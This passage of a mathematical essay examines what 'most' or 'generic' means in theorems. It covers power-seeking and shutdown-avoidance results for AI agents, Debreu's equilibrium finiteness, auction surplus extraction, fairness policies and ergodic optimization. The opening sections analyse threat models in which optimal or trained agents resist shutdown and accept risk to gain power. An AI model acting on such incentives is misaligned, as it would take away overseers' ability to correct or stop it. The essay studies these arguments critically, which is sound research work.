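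Neither proposition covers the robot's two doors, because the dock isn't among the outcomes available on the right. Proposition 3 does cover them, and it is close to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. If one branch contains a permuted copy of another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first branch as the second. This result depends on symmetry, and the advantage may not be strict. Suppose going up gives three outcomes probabilities $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac16$, while going down offers a choice between $\tfrac13, \tfrac12, \tfrac16$ and $\tfrac16, \tfrac23, \tfrac16$. The lower branch contains a permuted copy of the upper one and has an extra option. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second and down whenever it prefers the second to the first, so it is equally likely to go either way. Tarsney's Proposition 4 gives a strict advantage if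 the permuted copy lies in the larger set's interior.

Tarsney also proves that these results can't rank every pair of branches. Suppose there are three outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other two probability $\tfrac12$ each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to probability $\tfrac35$ and leaves the others at $\tfrac15$ each. An agent that dislikes just one outcome, with utilities 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and $\tfrac45$ from the second. An agent that likes just one, with utilities 1, 0 and 0, gets $\tfrac12$ from the first and $\tfrac35$ from the second. A symmetric and regular distribution can be concentrated near either kind of agent, so either branch can be almost certain to have the higher expected utility, depending on the distribution.

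If the three utilities are independent and uniform, ruling out an outcome is better with probability $\tfrac23$, because it is better exactly when the middle utility is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest, and the middle utility is uniformly distributed between them. Symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity together don't determine this probability, or even which branch is better more often.

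Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. It may reveal little about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He argues that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming. But he offers no argument that the goals of actual AI systems would be random in his sense, so his theorems don't establish a 50% chance for those systems.

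### A measure over beliefs about rewards

One objection to the orbit count is that "most" usually refers to a whole space, not to separate groups within it. On an online forum, a critic of Turner and colleagues proposed instead putting a probability measure on the space of distributions over reward functions, and asking whether one state has more power than another with probability above $\tfrac12$. This probability is well defined because the difference in power between two states is the expected value of a fixed measurable function of the rewards.

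Choosing the measure was the hard part because the space of distributions is infinite-dimensional and has no analogue of volume. The critic first tried drawing one reward function uniformly and using the distribution that gives it probability 1. This reduces the question to how many reward functions favor each state under a uniform distribution, so it adds nothing new. The critic then tried a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random distributions, centered on the uniform distribution. On average, this gives each set of reward functions a probability equal to its volume, so the result still depends heavily on the uniform distribution. The random distributions are also always discrete, which excludes every distribution with a density.

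The orbit theorem partly answers this objection. Take any measure on distributions that stays the same when we permute the states. Wherever the copy condition holds, the swap maps the distributions that favor the smaller set of options onto an equally probable set of distributions that favor the larger one. Distributions that favor the larger set are therefore at least as probable as those that favor the smaller one, whichever such measure we choose. But the critic can still ask why we should treat all states alike in our beliefs about an agent's goals.

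### Dreamland and robbery

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pursues this question with an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favor entering it.

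We can replace the cleaning robot's dock with 100 docks and let the robot stay in whichever one has the highest reward. If all the rewards are different, one of the docks is the best final room in 100 out of every 102 orderings. Most orderings favored the right door before, but now about 98% favor shutdown.

Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If counting states predicts how agents behave, designers can prevent agents from resisting shutdown by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat the docks as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behavior.

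The second answer seems more plausible. If all 100 docks must have the same reward, only three numbers matter. When these are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the docks have the highest reward one time in three. Reward functions that value the docks equally form a null set in the 102-dimensional goal space, but a sensible designer might produce only these. The count therefore depends on which differences between states the agent's goal can reflect. The same question arises for the original theorem, which treats shutdown as one state and survival as many.

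Thorstad also calls permutations "motivationally inert". An agent maximizes its own values, regardless of how it would behave if those values were rearranged. Counting permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of the rearranged values, but the model includes no training process from which to infer this.

His example is someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who gives these outcomes the values 1 and $-100$. Swapping the values would make robbery attractive, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become a robber. If we add blackmail at $-150$ and murder at $-500$, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Adding crimes to the list doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

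The example is convincing for a person whose upbringing favored helping, but it doesn't establish that AI training favors good goals as reliably. Thorstad argues elsewhere in the paper that capable models are unlikely to misunderstand human values badly, and supports this partly with sensible answers from the language model GPT-4o. Such answers are evidence of moral understanding, but weaker evidence of what an agent will pursue when it acts. As in the dispute over scheming, weakening a counting argument for a behavior doesn't show that the behavior is unlikely.

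Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function whose optimal policies don't seek power in harmful ways.

A partial reply is available if random programs generate the reward functions and each extra bit of code halves a program's probability. A program whose reward function favors shutdown can be made to favor survival by adding code that performs the swap. If that code takes $b$ bits, survival is optimal with at least $2^{-b}$ times the probability that only shutdown is. For $b = 20$, this factor is about one in a million. Such a process can't rule out survival-seeking goals, but they could still be very rare. The swap may also take more code to describe in complicated environments, which would lower the bound.

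Thorstad's other main objection is to the conclusion people draw from the theorems, because resisting shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent with more of it is better placed to achieve whatever goals it has, and these could include saving whales. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

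### Small biases and certain incentives

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires but reaches weaker conclusions. He finds that instrumental rationality is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's desires, or that offer more choices later. In a forum comment, Gallow explains that a "bias" toward one of $N$ available choices means only that the agent makes it with probability above $1/N$. With 50 choices, a probability of 3% is already a bias. Like the orbit count, this result describes a tendency across goals, but a behavior can be favored in Gallow's sense and still be rare.

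Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still informative, because they show that agents would accept some risk to gain power.

The branch that lets an agent raise one of three outcomes to probability $\tfrac12$ illustrates this. Suppose the agent can reach it only by risking its worst outcome with probability $p$, and otherwise gets each outcome with probability $\tfrac13$. Set its lowest utility to 0, its highest to 1 and the middle one to $b$. Taking the risk is worth $(1-p)(2+b)/4$, and declining is worth $(1+b)/3$. The agent takes the risk whenever

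$$p < 1 - \frac{4(1+b)}{3(2+b)}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $b = 1$, where it equals $\tfrac19$. Every agent with a non-constant utility function would therefore accept a 10% risk of its worst outcome to reach this branch. This result holds for any distribution over such goals, provided the branch offers extra control over every outcome.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) avoids distributions in another way, by restricting the goal space to goals that require the agent to keep operating for some time. An earlier shutdown makes every such goal harder to achieve, so the argument doesn't need a notion of "most". It doesn't cover goals that lack this requirement, such as a robot's goal of being in its dock. Clark also notes that Gallow's analysis does not find better than even odds that a random agent promotes its own survival, and concedes that knowing the direction of an effect without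 its magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

### Reward functions, goals and retargetability

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. The theorems also assume that a reward function describes the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that this is sometimes roughly true, as for a chess program rewarded only for winning, and sometimes false. Many training methods use rewards to adjust a network's parameters, which doesn't guarantee that the resulting network will try to obtain reward in new situations. Turner later called it a misconception that reward functions specify goals. If he is right, a result that holds for most reward functions may not hold for most of the goals that agents acquire.

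*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision or a trained policy. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$. By the same counting argument as before, at least as many parameters in each orbit favor $B$ as favor $A$.

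If $n$ different permutations each turn every parameter that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$, and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least $n$ times as many parameters in the orbit favor $B$ as favor $A$. In a simplified Pac-Man with one outcome for death and two for survival, utility maximizers satisfy this condition with $n = 2$, since four of the six orderings favor survival and two favor death. An agent that always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility is also retargetable, even though it is not optimal. An agent that chooses death regardless of its parameter is not retargetable.

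Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a series of rooms. They consider rewards that depend on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room than if the player stays in it. An agent that maximizes this final reward will therefore leave the room under most such reward functions. The reward functions that lead it to leave outnumber those that lead it to stay by roughly the ratio of possible screens outside the room to possible screens inside it.

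The result for trained agents depends on how well they explore. The deep Q-network (DQN), an early deep learning method for video games, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better methods, such as Go-Explore, to be more retargetable. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to direct toward different outcomes, and so will show stronger tendencies of this kind.

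The size of the majority also depends on the goal space. Rewards based only on the items the player carries, such as keys and swords, have a few adjustable weights. Permuting those weights gives a much smaller orbit than permuting rewards among all possible screens, and the large ratio between screens no longer applies. Developers are more likely to choose weights for items than an arbitrary reward for every screen.

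Turner and Tadepalli's definition can account for such restrictions by counting only a chosen set of parameters, but the permutations must then stay inside that set. If training could produce only goals that rank helping the old lady above robbing her, no permutation that reverses the ranking would be allowed, and the theorem would not apply. Retargetability answers the objection that real agents are not optimal, but it still weights every counted parameter equally.

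The main claims rely on different notions of size:

| Claim | Notion used | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most reward functions favor the larger set of final states | Majority in each orbit | The larger set contains a copy of the smaller; equal weight within orbits; optimal policies for average reward |
| At least $n$ times as many parameters favor $B$ as favor $A$ | Majority in each orbit | $n$ suitable permutations; equal weight within orbits; no optimality |
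| A random agent is strictly more likely to choose a branch that adds lotteries | Positive probability on an open set | Regularity; random choice in ties |
| A random agent is at least as likely to choose a branch that contains a permuted copy of another | Probability measure | Symmetry; random choice in ties |
| All agents except those with constant utilities choose a branch that extends another in every direction | All but a set that is null and nowhere dense | Expected utility maximization; for "with probability 1", constant utilities must have probability zero |
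| Random desires produce a bias towards a choice | Probability above $1/N$ | A stated distribution over desires |
| Agents from a given training process will probably avoid shutdown | Probability under the selection process | Evidence about the goals that the process produces |

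## Generic economies, from Debreu to prevalence

Turner and colleagues could define "most" without measuring the whole goal space. Economists have proved theorems about generic preferences and endowments since 1970, and they usually had to choose a notion of size for the whole space. They have used volume, category and prevalence, and in one long dispute the last two led to opposite conclusions.

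### Debreu's theorem

In an exchange economy, consumers start with endowments of several goods and trade at market prices. Prices are in equilibrium if the total demand for each good equals the amount available. Economists use equilibria to predict prices, so a model with a continuum of equilibria is of little use to them.

Such models are easy to build. Suppose Ann's utility from $x$ kilos of rice and $y$ kilos of tea is $x - 1/(y-1)$, and Bob's is $y - 1/(x-1)$. Ann starts with 2 kilos of rice and 1 of tea, Bob with 1 of rice and 2 of tea. If a kilo of tea trades for $p$ kilos of rice, Ann buys tea until $1/(y-1)^2 = p$. She therefore wants $1/\sqrt p$ more kilos of tea in exchange for $\sqrt p$ kilos of rice. By the same reasoning, Bob wants $\sqrt p$ more kilos of rice in exchange for $1/\sqrt p$ kilos of tea. The two plans match at any price between $\tfrac14$ and 4, so all these prices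 are equilibria.

If Ann starts with $s$ extra kilos of tea and Bob with $t$ extra kilos of rice, Ann buys $s$ kilos less tea, and Bob, who needs $t$ kilos less rice, sells $t/p$ kilos less tea. Their plans then match only when $p = t/s$. One extra gram of tea for Ann and two extra grams of rice for Bob make the price 2, but two grams of tea and one of rice make it $\tfrac12$. Among economies near the original one, only those with $s = t = 0$ have a continuum of equilibria, and they form part of a plane in the four-dimensional space of endowments.

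*Economies with a Finite Set of Equilibria* (Debreu 1970) fixes the consumers' smooth demand functions and lets their endowments vary. With $m$ consumers and $\ell$ goods, an economy is a list of $\ell m$ positive numbers, so sets of economies have volume in the ordinary sense. Debreu proved that every economy outside a closed null set has finitely many equilibria.

The proof starts from a price and works back to the endowments for which it is an equilibrium. Suppose there are two goods and two consumers, Ann and Bob, and we choose a price, Ann's wealth and Bob's endowment. The demand functions then determine what both consume. Subtracting Bob's endowment from their total consumption gives the endowment Ann must have for the markets to clear. This defines a smooth map from the four chosen numbers to the four endowment numbers that describe an economy, and every equilibrium of every economy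 arises in this way.

If an economy is not a critical value of the map, the inverse function theorem implies that each of its equilibria is isolated. Sard's theorem implies that the critical values form a null set. Debreu also assumes that some consumer's demand grows without limit as any price approaches zero. This keeps equilibrium prices away from zero, which makes the set of critical values closed and each economy's set of equilibria compact. Since a compact set of isolated points is finite, every economy that is not a critical value has finitely many equilibria.

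In Ann and Bob's economy, the map sends a whole curve of inputs to the same point, so that economy is a critical value. (Their demands have corners at prices where one of them runs out of a good, which Debreu's assumptions exclude, but the prices between $\tfrac14$ and 4 avoid those corners.)

### Why economists wanted a closed null set

Debreu noted that a null set could be dense, in which case no measurement of endowments with a margin of error could show that an economy is not an exception. He therefore asked that the null set also be closed, so that a sufficiently precise measurement can confirm that an economy is outside it.

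According to *On the topology of the set of critical equilibria*, Debreu also showed that equilibrium prices vary continuously with endowments outside the closed null set. Economists need this to predict the effect of a small tax or a slightly worse harvest. But continuity alone doesn't make the effect small. Ann and Bob's price moves from 2 to $\tfrac12$ when each endowment changes by a gram, although the economy is regular both before and after.

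A closed null set can still matter for an economy that changes over time, because a continuous path can cross a set of measure zero (Balasko 2012). For example, a path from one side of a plane to the other must cross the plane, even though the plane has zero volume. Similarly, a robot whose rewards change continuously from favoring the kitchen to favoring the office must at some point value them equally. A theorem about almost every economy, or almost every goal, therefore applies to a single draw but doesn't guarantee that a path avoids the exceptions.

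### Varying preferences

Debreu held demand fixed and varied endowments, which leaves out variation in utility functions, the part of an economy that most resembles a goal. When utility functions vary too, the space of economies is infinite-dimensional and has no analogue of volume, so early extensions used topology. Dierker and Dierker (1972), in *The Local Uniqueness of Equilibria*, proved that economies with finitely many equilibria are dense under a very weak topology, but needed a strong one to show that equilibria vary continuously. Hazewinkel's *A Complement to a Paper of Debreu* (1972) also put topologies on the data that Debreu had held fixed.

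This approach is still in use. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) proves finiteness for an open dense set of economies, defined by their aggregate excess demand functions. The title uses "almost always" in the topological sense, so the theorem by itself does not give a probability.

Voting theory went through the same change. *Generic Core-Emptiness in Spatial Models of Voting* (Greinecker, 2009) recounts how Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an alternative can rarely survive every majority vote against it. With an odd number of voters and smooth utilities, such an alternative must be one voter's favorite, and the other voters must pair off so that the gradients of their utilities point in opposite directions. Economists wanted to show that these conditions almost never hold. Their first topological theorems were wrong, and Jeffrey Banks gave the first rigorous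 one in 1995. Greinecker proves versions that use prevalence, which he prefers because it can be interpreted in terms of random distortions.

With three voters and alternatives in a plane, adding an independent random linear function to each voter's utility shifts each gradient by a random vector. By Sard's theorem, the first voter's gradient is then zero at only countably many points, with probability 1. Plott's condition holds at one of these points only if the second voter's gradient lies on the line through the origin and the third voter's gradient. A line has area zero, so with probability 1 the condition fails at all of these points, including the first voter's favorite. The same argument applies to the other two voters. Therefore, for almost every triple of smooth utilities, in the sense of prevalence, every alternative has another that a majority prefers to it.

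### Prevalence inside a convex set

The voting argument allows any smooth utility function. Economists usually assume more, for example that utility is increasing and concave, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The concave functions form a shy set in the space of continuous functions on $[0,1]$, as do the continuously differentiable ones, and a nowhere differentiable function serves as the probe for both. Every subset of a shy set is shy, so ordinary prevalence cannot distinguish a property that nearly all concave utilities have from one that hardly any have.

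Endowments cause a similar problem when there are infinitely many goods, such as one for each future date. If an endowment is a list of quantities whose squares have a finite sum, its entries approach zero, so an arbitrarily small change can make one of them negative. The set of lists with no negative entries therefore contains no open ball.

Anderson and Zame (2001), in *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, solved this by defining shyness relative to a convex set $C$. They considered the topological notions "less compelling" substitutes that economists had adopted for lack of a measure. Relative prevalence extends the notion Debreu used, but topological genericity doesn't, because in finite dimensions, where Debreu's notion applies, a topologically generic set can have volume zero.

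Their simpler definition uses noise from a finite-dimensional space of directions $H$. A subset $E$ of $C$ is *finitely shy* in $C$ if some shifted copy of $H$ meets $C$ in a set of positive volume and every shifted copy of $H$ meets $E$ in a set of volume zero. The first condition ensures that some of the noise stays inside $C$.

For example, take the increasing concave utilities $u$ on $[0,1]$ that are indifferent between $\tfrac12$ for certain and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise:

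$$u(\tfrac12) = 0.7\,u(1) + 0.3\,u(0).$$

Let $H$ be the multiples of $w(x) = x$. Adding a positive multiple of $w$ to an increasing concave function leaves it increasing and concave, so the first condition holds. Adding $tw$ to any function changes the left side by $0.5t$ and the right side by $0.7t$, so exactly one $t$ produces indifference. Therefore, almost every increasing concave utility function represents a strict preference between the two options.

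A countable union of finitely shy sets need not be finitely shy, because each set may require different directions. Anderson and Zame therefore give a second, more complicated definition. Every finitely shy set satisfies it, and so does any countable union of sets that satisfy it. They use relative prevalence to extend Debreu's conclusion to cases his theorem does not cover, such as economies in which some consumers have none of certain goods. They also prove that a generic game with smooth payoffs and a continuum of actions has finitely many pure-strategy equilibria (those in which no player randomizes).

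With infinitely many goods, there are infinitely many prices, and Sard's theorem for finite-dimensional spaces no longer applies directly. But if there are finitely many consumers, say $n$, economists can describe an equilibrium by $n$ weights, one for each consumer, that make everyone's spending equal their wealth. This gives $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, with parameters that may be infinite-dimensional. *A prevalent transversality theorem for Lipschitz functions* (2006) covers equations of this form when the parameters lie in a convex set. Economists have used such methods to show that equilibria are generically determinate if utility curves enough near every bundle of goods, a condition that rules out perfect substitutes.

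### Can a seller extract the whole surplus?

Category and prevalence led to opposite answers to a question about auctions. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller who doesn't know what buyers are willing to pay can often take their entire gain from trade, in which case the buyers' private information would be worth nothing to them.

Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 1 or 2. Each value is equally likely, and the two bidders' values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so honest bidding is optimal. A bidder with value 2 gains 1 when the other has value 1, which happens 20% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.2. A bidder with value 1 gains nothing.

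The seller now adds a condition of entry. Each bidder pays $\tfrac{4}{15}$ if the other bids 2, and receives $\tfrac1{15}$ if the other bids 1. The expected fee is

$$0.2\left(-\tfrac1{15}\right) + 0.8\left(\tfrac4{15}\right) = 0.2$$

for a bidder with value 2, and

$$0.8\left(-\tfrac1{15}\right) + 0.2\left(\tfrac4{15}\right) = 0$$

for a bidder with value 1. No bidder can change the fee by bidding differently, so honest bidding is still optimal, and the seller takes the whole surplus.

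The scheme works because the two types of bidder have different beliefs about their rival. If the values were independent, any such fee would cost both types the same on average, and a fee of 0.2 would drive away bidders with value 1. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) explain in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction* that, with finitely many types, the seller can extract the full surplus if and only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs of the same bidder's other types.

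When each bidder has two types, the joint probabilities form a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$. The two row types have the same beliefs exactly when $ad = bc$. This equation defines a closed null set, so full extraction is generic in both the measure and the topological sense. With more types, the result still holds if each bidder's rivals have enough types between them.

### Heifetz and Neeman's mixtures

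Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, objected to fixing the number of types in advance. A bidder's type consists of a valuation and beliefs about the other bidders, and a *prior* here is a joint probability distribution over all bidders' types. They consider a space that includes priors with any number of types.

They argue that the space should be convex. A seller who could hold prior $f$ or prior $g$ could also be unsure which is right, and so hold a mixture of the two. Mixing two models with two types per bidder generally gives a model with four per bidder, so Crémer and McLean's space is not convex.

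Full extraction requires that a bidder's beliefs reveal the bidder's valuation. If two types had the same beliefs but different valuations, the one with the higher valuation could imitate the other and keep some surplus. A prior is *revealing* if this problem has probability zero. Heifetz and Neeman prove that a mixture of two priors, with positive weight on each, is revealing if and only if both priors are. A non-revealing prior makes the mixture non-revealing because its types keep their beliefs and still have positive probability.

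It follows that the revealing priors are finitely shy in any convex family that contains a non-revealing one, under mild technical conditions. Let $f$ be revealing and $g$ non-revealing, and use the multiples of $g - f$ as noise. Suppose that a line in this direction contained two revealing priors $f_1$ and $f_2$, with $f_1 - f_2 = c(g - f)$ and $c > 0$. Then

$$\frac{f_1 + cf}{1 + c} = \frac{f_2 + cg}{1 + c}.$$

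The left side is revealing because it is a mixture of revealing priors, but the right side is not, because it contains $g$. This contradiction shows that each line contains at most one revealing prior, so full extraction is generically impossible in Heifetz and Neeman's sense.

### Chen and Xiong's approximations

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reached the opposite conclusion for priors on the *universal type space*, which contains every possible combination of valuations, beliefs about others' valuations, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. This is one of the spaces Heifetz and Neeman used, but Chen and Xiong asked whether the priors that allow full extraction are comeager.

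Chen and Xiong first approximate any prior by priors with finitely many types, and then approximate those by finite priors that satisfy Crémer and McLean's condition. The priors that allow full extraction are therefore dense. If a scheme extracts everything under one of these finite priors, the seller can extend its payments continuously to all types and lower them slightly. Under any sufficiently close prior, the scheme still extracts nearly everything from nearly all types, and the seller can exclude the few types that would lose by taking part. Chen and Xiong prove openness in a supplement. So for each tolerance $\varepsilon$, the priors that let the seller extract all but $\varepsilon$ of the expected surplus contain an open dense set. Intersecting these sets for $\varepsilon = 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on gives a comeager set of priors that allow extraction to within every tolerance.

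The two theorems are compatible. Chen and Xiong require only that extraction can come arbitrarily close to the full surplus, but Heifetz and Neeman point out that a non-revealing prior fails this test too, because some fixed share of the surplus cannot be extracted. The set of priors that pass the test is therefore both comeager and shy.

Mixtures of priors show how this happens. Suppose a prior $f$ allows full extraction, a prior $g$ has independent values, and both offer the same expected surplus. If a mixture puts weight $\theta$ on $g$ and the rest on $f$, the seller can extract at least $1 - \theta$ of the total surplus by treating the two groups of types separately. A tolerance of 1% therefore allows any $\theta$ up to 1%, and a tolerance of 0.1% allows any $\theta$ up to 0.1%. Only $\theta = 0$ meets every tolerance, and a random $\theta$ is zero with probability zero. The open dense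 sets shrink around the priors that allow full extraction, much as the intervals in Oxtoby's proof shrink around the rationals.

A seller would be happy with 99% of the surplus. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that for any small $\varepsilon$, neither the set of priors that allow the seller to extract at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the surplus nor its complement is shy. If they are right, we cannot use prevalence to determine how often a seller can extract nearly everything, just as we cannot use it to determine how often the cleaning robot goes to its dock. For the seller, we would need a probability distribution over priors.

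Other papers changed the space as well as the notion of size. Paulo Barelli argued in 2009 that models in which beliefs determine preferences are exceptional even topologically. Chen and Xiong (2011), in *The genericity of beliefs-determine-preferences models revisited*, found difficulties in his approach and proved the opposite for a modified definition. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2014) fixed the set of types, varied the function that assigns beliefs to types, and found that the property is topologically generic among these functions. In 2017 they extended this result to the stronger condition needed for almost full extraction. They also objected that Heifetz and Neeman's result depends on a family of models that contains the unions of its members, which can be restrictive.

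Yet Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice. They think a seller is unlikely to know precisely enough what each type believes. In the painting auction, suppose the bidders' values match 70% of the time instead of 80%. A bidder with value 1 now expects to pay

$$0.7\left(-\tfrac1{15}\right) + 0.3\left(\tfrac4{15}\right) = \tfrac1{30}$$

and so stays away. This explanation is about what sellers know, and it would hold whichever side was right about genericity. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022), in *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, build such ignorance into the model by letting the seller know only a set of possible beliefs for each type. Full extraction is then neither generically possible nor generically impossible, under both topological and measure-theoretic notions.

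### Fair admissions policies

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) later used relative prevalence in machine learning. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, they study rules for decisions such as college admissions. One fairness definition they examine, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted. The same must hold among applicants who would not graduate.

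The theorem concerns a class of utility functions that all agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but may differ in how much they value diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy within the same limit on admissions is better according to every utility function in the class. For almost every joint distribution of applicants' characteristics and outcomes, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. Under further conditions, the same holds for two other kinds of causal fairness.

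Here, "almost every" refers to populations of applicants. The theorem covers every utility function in a class chosen in advance, so it is not a claim about almost all goals.

The proof uses the fact that an efficient policy must set a threshold for each group and admit everyone above it. Suppose there are two groups. Equal admission rates among those who would not graduate tie the second group's threshold to the first's, and the limit on admissions then fixes both. The one remaining candidate policy must also satisfy another equation, equal admission rates among those who would graduate, and there is no threshold left to adjust. The proof then changes the population by moving a random number of one group's future graduates from below their threshold to above it, and the same number of the other group's future graduates the opposite way. The total number admitted and the rates among those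 who would not graduate stay the same, so the candidate policy does not change, but with probability 1 the equation no longer holds. Nilforoshan and colleagues use relative prevalence to combine these small changes into a result about the whole space of distributions.

The theorem doesn't establish how much better the alternative is. If a population is close to an exception, the gain may be tiny. To measure the loss, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants. In that example, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their preparation, to satisfy some definitions of fairness. This is strong evidence about the simulated population, but the loss in other populations depends on their actual distributions.

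The theorem also excludes populations in which many applicants have exactly the same utility, as could happen at a college that sorts applicants into a few broad bands. More policies can then be efficient. Another exception is a population in which the two groups have identical distributions of test scores and graduation prospects. Admitting everyone above a single threshold then satisfies counterfactual equalized odds and maximizes the number of graduates. Such populations form a negligible set, but a government could deliberately produce one by giving both groups the same opportunities.

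## How the choice of topology changes what is generic

When there are finitely many states, every norm on the space of reward functions gives the same open sets, and therefore the same meager sets. When the states form a continuum, different norms can give different meager sets, and a property that is topologically generic under one distance can fail for every function in some ball under another. A claim about "generic" reward functions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the space of functions and the topology on it.

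### Closeness in values and closeness in slopes

Under the largest-gap distance, also called the uniform distance, two reward curves are close if their values are close everywhere. The Lipschitz distance also depends on steepness. A function $f$ is *Lipschitz* if some number $L$ satisfies $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$, and the smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz distance between two curves is their largest gap plus the Lipschitz constant of their difference. For curves with continuous slopes, that constant is the largest gap between their slopes at any point.

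Consider the curves

$$R(x) = x \quad\text{and}\quad S(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$$

on $[0,1]$. Their uniform distance is 0.001, but their slopes differ by up to 10, so their Lipschitz distance is 10.001. A robot that finds the best temperature ends up at or very near $x = 1$ under both. A robot that adjusts the temperature in tiny steps, as long as the reward keeps rising, reaches $x = 1$ under $R$. Under $S$ it stops almost at once, because $S$ has a peak about every 0.0006.

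Whether getting stuck is generic depends on the distance used. Under the uniform distance, a comeager set of continuous curves have no derivative anywhere. Such a curve doesn't rise or fall steadily on any interval, so it has a peak in every interval, and the step-by-step robot gets stuck near its starting point. But every curve at Lipschitz distance less than 1 from $R$ is increasing, so the robot reaches $x = 1$. Getting stuck is therefore not generic among Lipschitz curves under the Lipschitz distance.

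### A cycle that small changes can dislodge

*Ergodic optimization* studies which paths have the highest long-run average reward when the motion is fixed but the reward can vary. For example, suppose the state is a point $x$ on a circle of circumference 1, and each step moves it to $2x$, minus 1 if $2x$ is at least 1. This map is *expanding* because it doubles small distances. The agent receives $R(x)$ at each step and can choose only where to start.

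Take $R(x) = -\cos 2\pi x$. The state $x = \tfrac12$ has the highest reward, 1, but it leads to $x = 0$, where the reward is $-1$ forever. The cycle between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ earns $\tfrac12$ at every step, and no path does better. To see this, write $c = \cos 2\pi x$. The cosine at the next state is $2c^2 - 1$. In the long run, the average over next states equals the average over current states, so if $m$ is the average of $c$, then

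$$m = 2\,\text{avg}(c^2) - 1 \ge 2m^2 - 1.$$

This means that $m \ge -\tfrac12$, so the average reward is at most $\tfrac12$.

If we now lower the reward by 0.1 at $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, but leave it unchanged at distances above 0.00016 from them, the two-state cycle earns 0.4 per step. An 11-step cycle that starts at $\tfrac{682}{2047}$, just outside one of these dips, avoids both and earns about 0.427. Even if the dips are only 0.001 deep, a cycle of 1,001 steps can earn more than the two-state cycle, because over one round it earns only about 0.81 less than it would at the original $\tfrac12$ per step. But the dips must be narrow enough for the longer cycle to miss them, so their slopes exceed 600 in the first case and $10^{298}$ in the second.

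This trick fails if the change in reward has slope at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. A path near the two-state cycle doubles its distance from the cycle at each step, so the distances during one visit add up to less than twice the final distance. The change can therefore favor the path over the cycle by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ per visit, however long the visit lasts. Each departure from the cycle loses a fixed amount of reward, so the cycle remains best when $\varepsilon$ is small.

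### Opposite theorems about the best path

The narrow-dip argument applies to every cycle. *Ergodic optimization, zero temperature limits and the max-plus algebra* (2013) explains that the set of continuous rewards for which a given cycle is best contains no ball under the uniform distance. There are only countably many cycles, so for a comeager set of continuous rewards, no cycle is best.

Thierry Bousch and Oliver Jenkinson proved that, for expanding maps of the circle, a topologically generic continuous reward has only one best long-run behavior, which spends a positive share of its time in every open set. *Ergodic optimization for continuous functions on non-Markov shifts* (2024) describes how others extended this. Julien Brémont showed that in many systems the best behavior generically has entropy zero, which roughly means that its past determines its future. Ian Morris combined the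 two results for a wide class of chaotic systems. However, Mao Shinoda showed that, for a related class of systems, there is a dense set of continuous rewards that each have uncountably many best behaviors with positive entropy.

By contrast, Contreras (2013) proved in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit* that, for any expanding map, every reward in an open dense set of Lipschitz rewards has a single best behavior, which is a cycle. Here "open" and "dense" refer to the Lipschitz distance.

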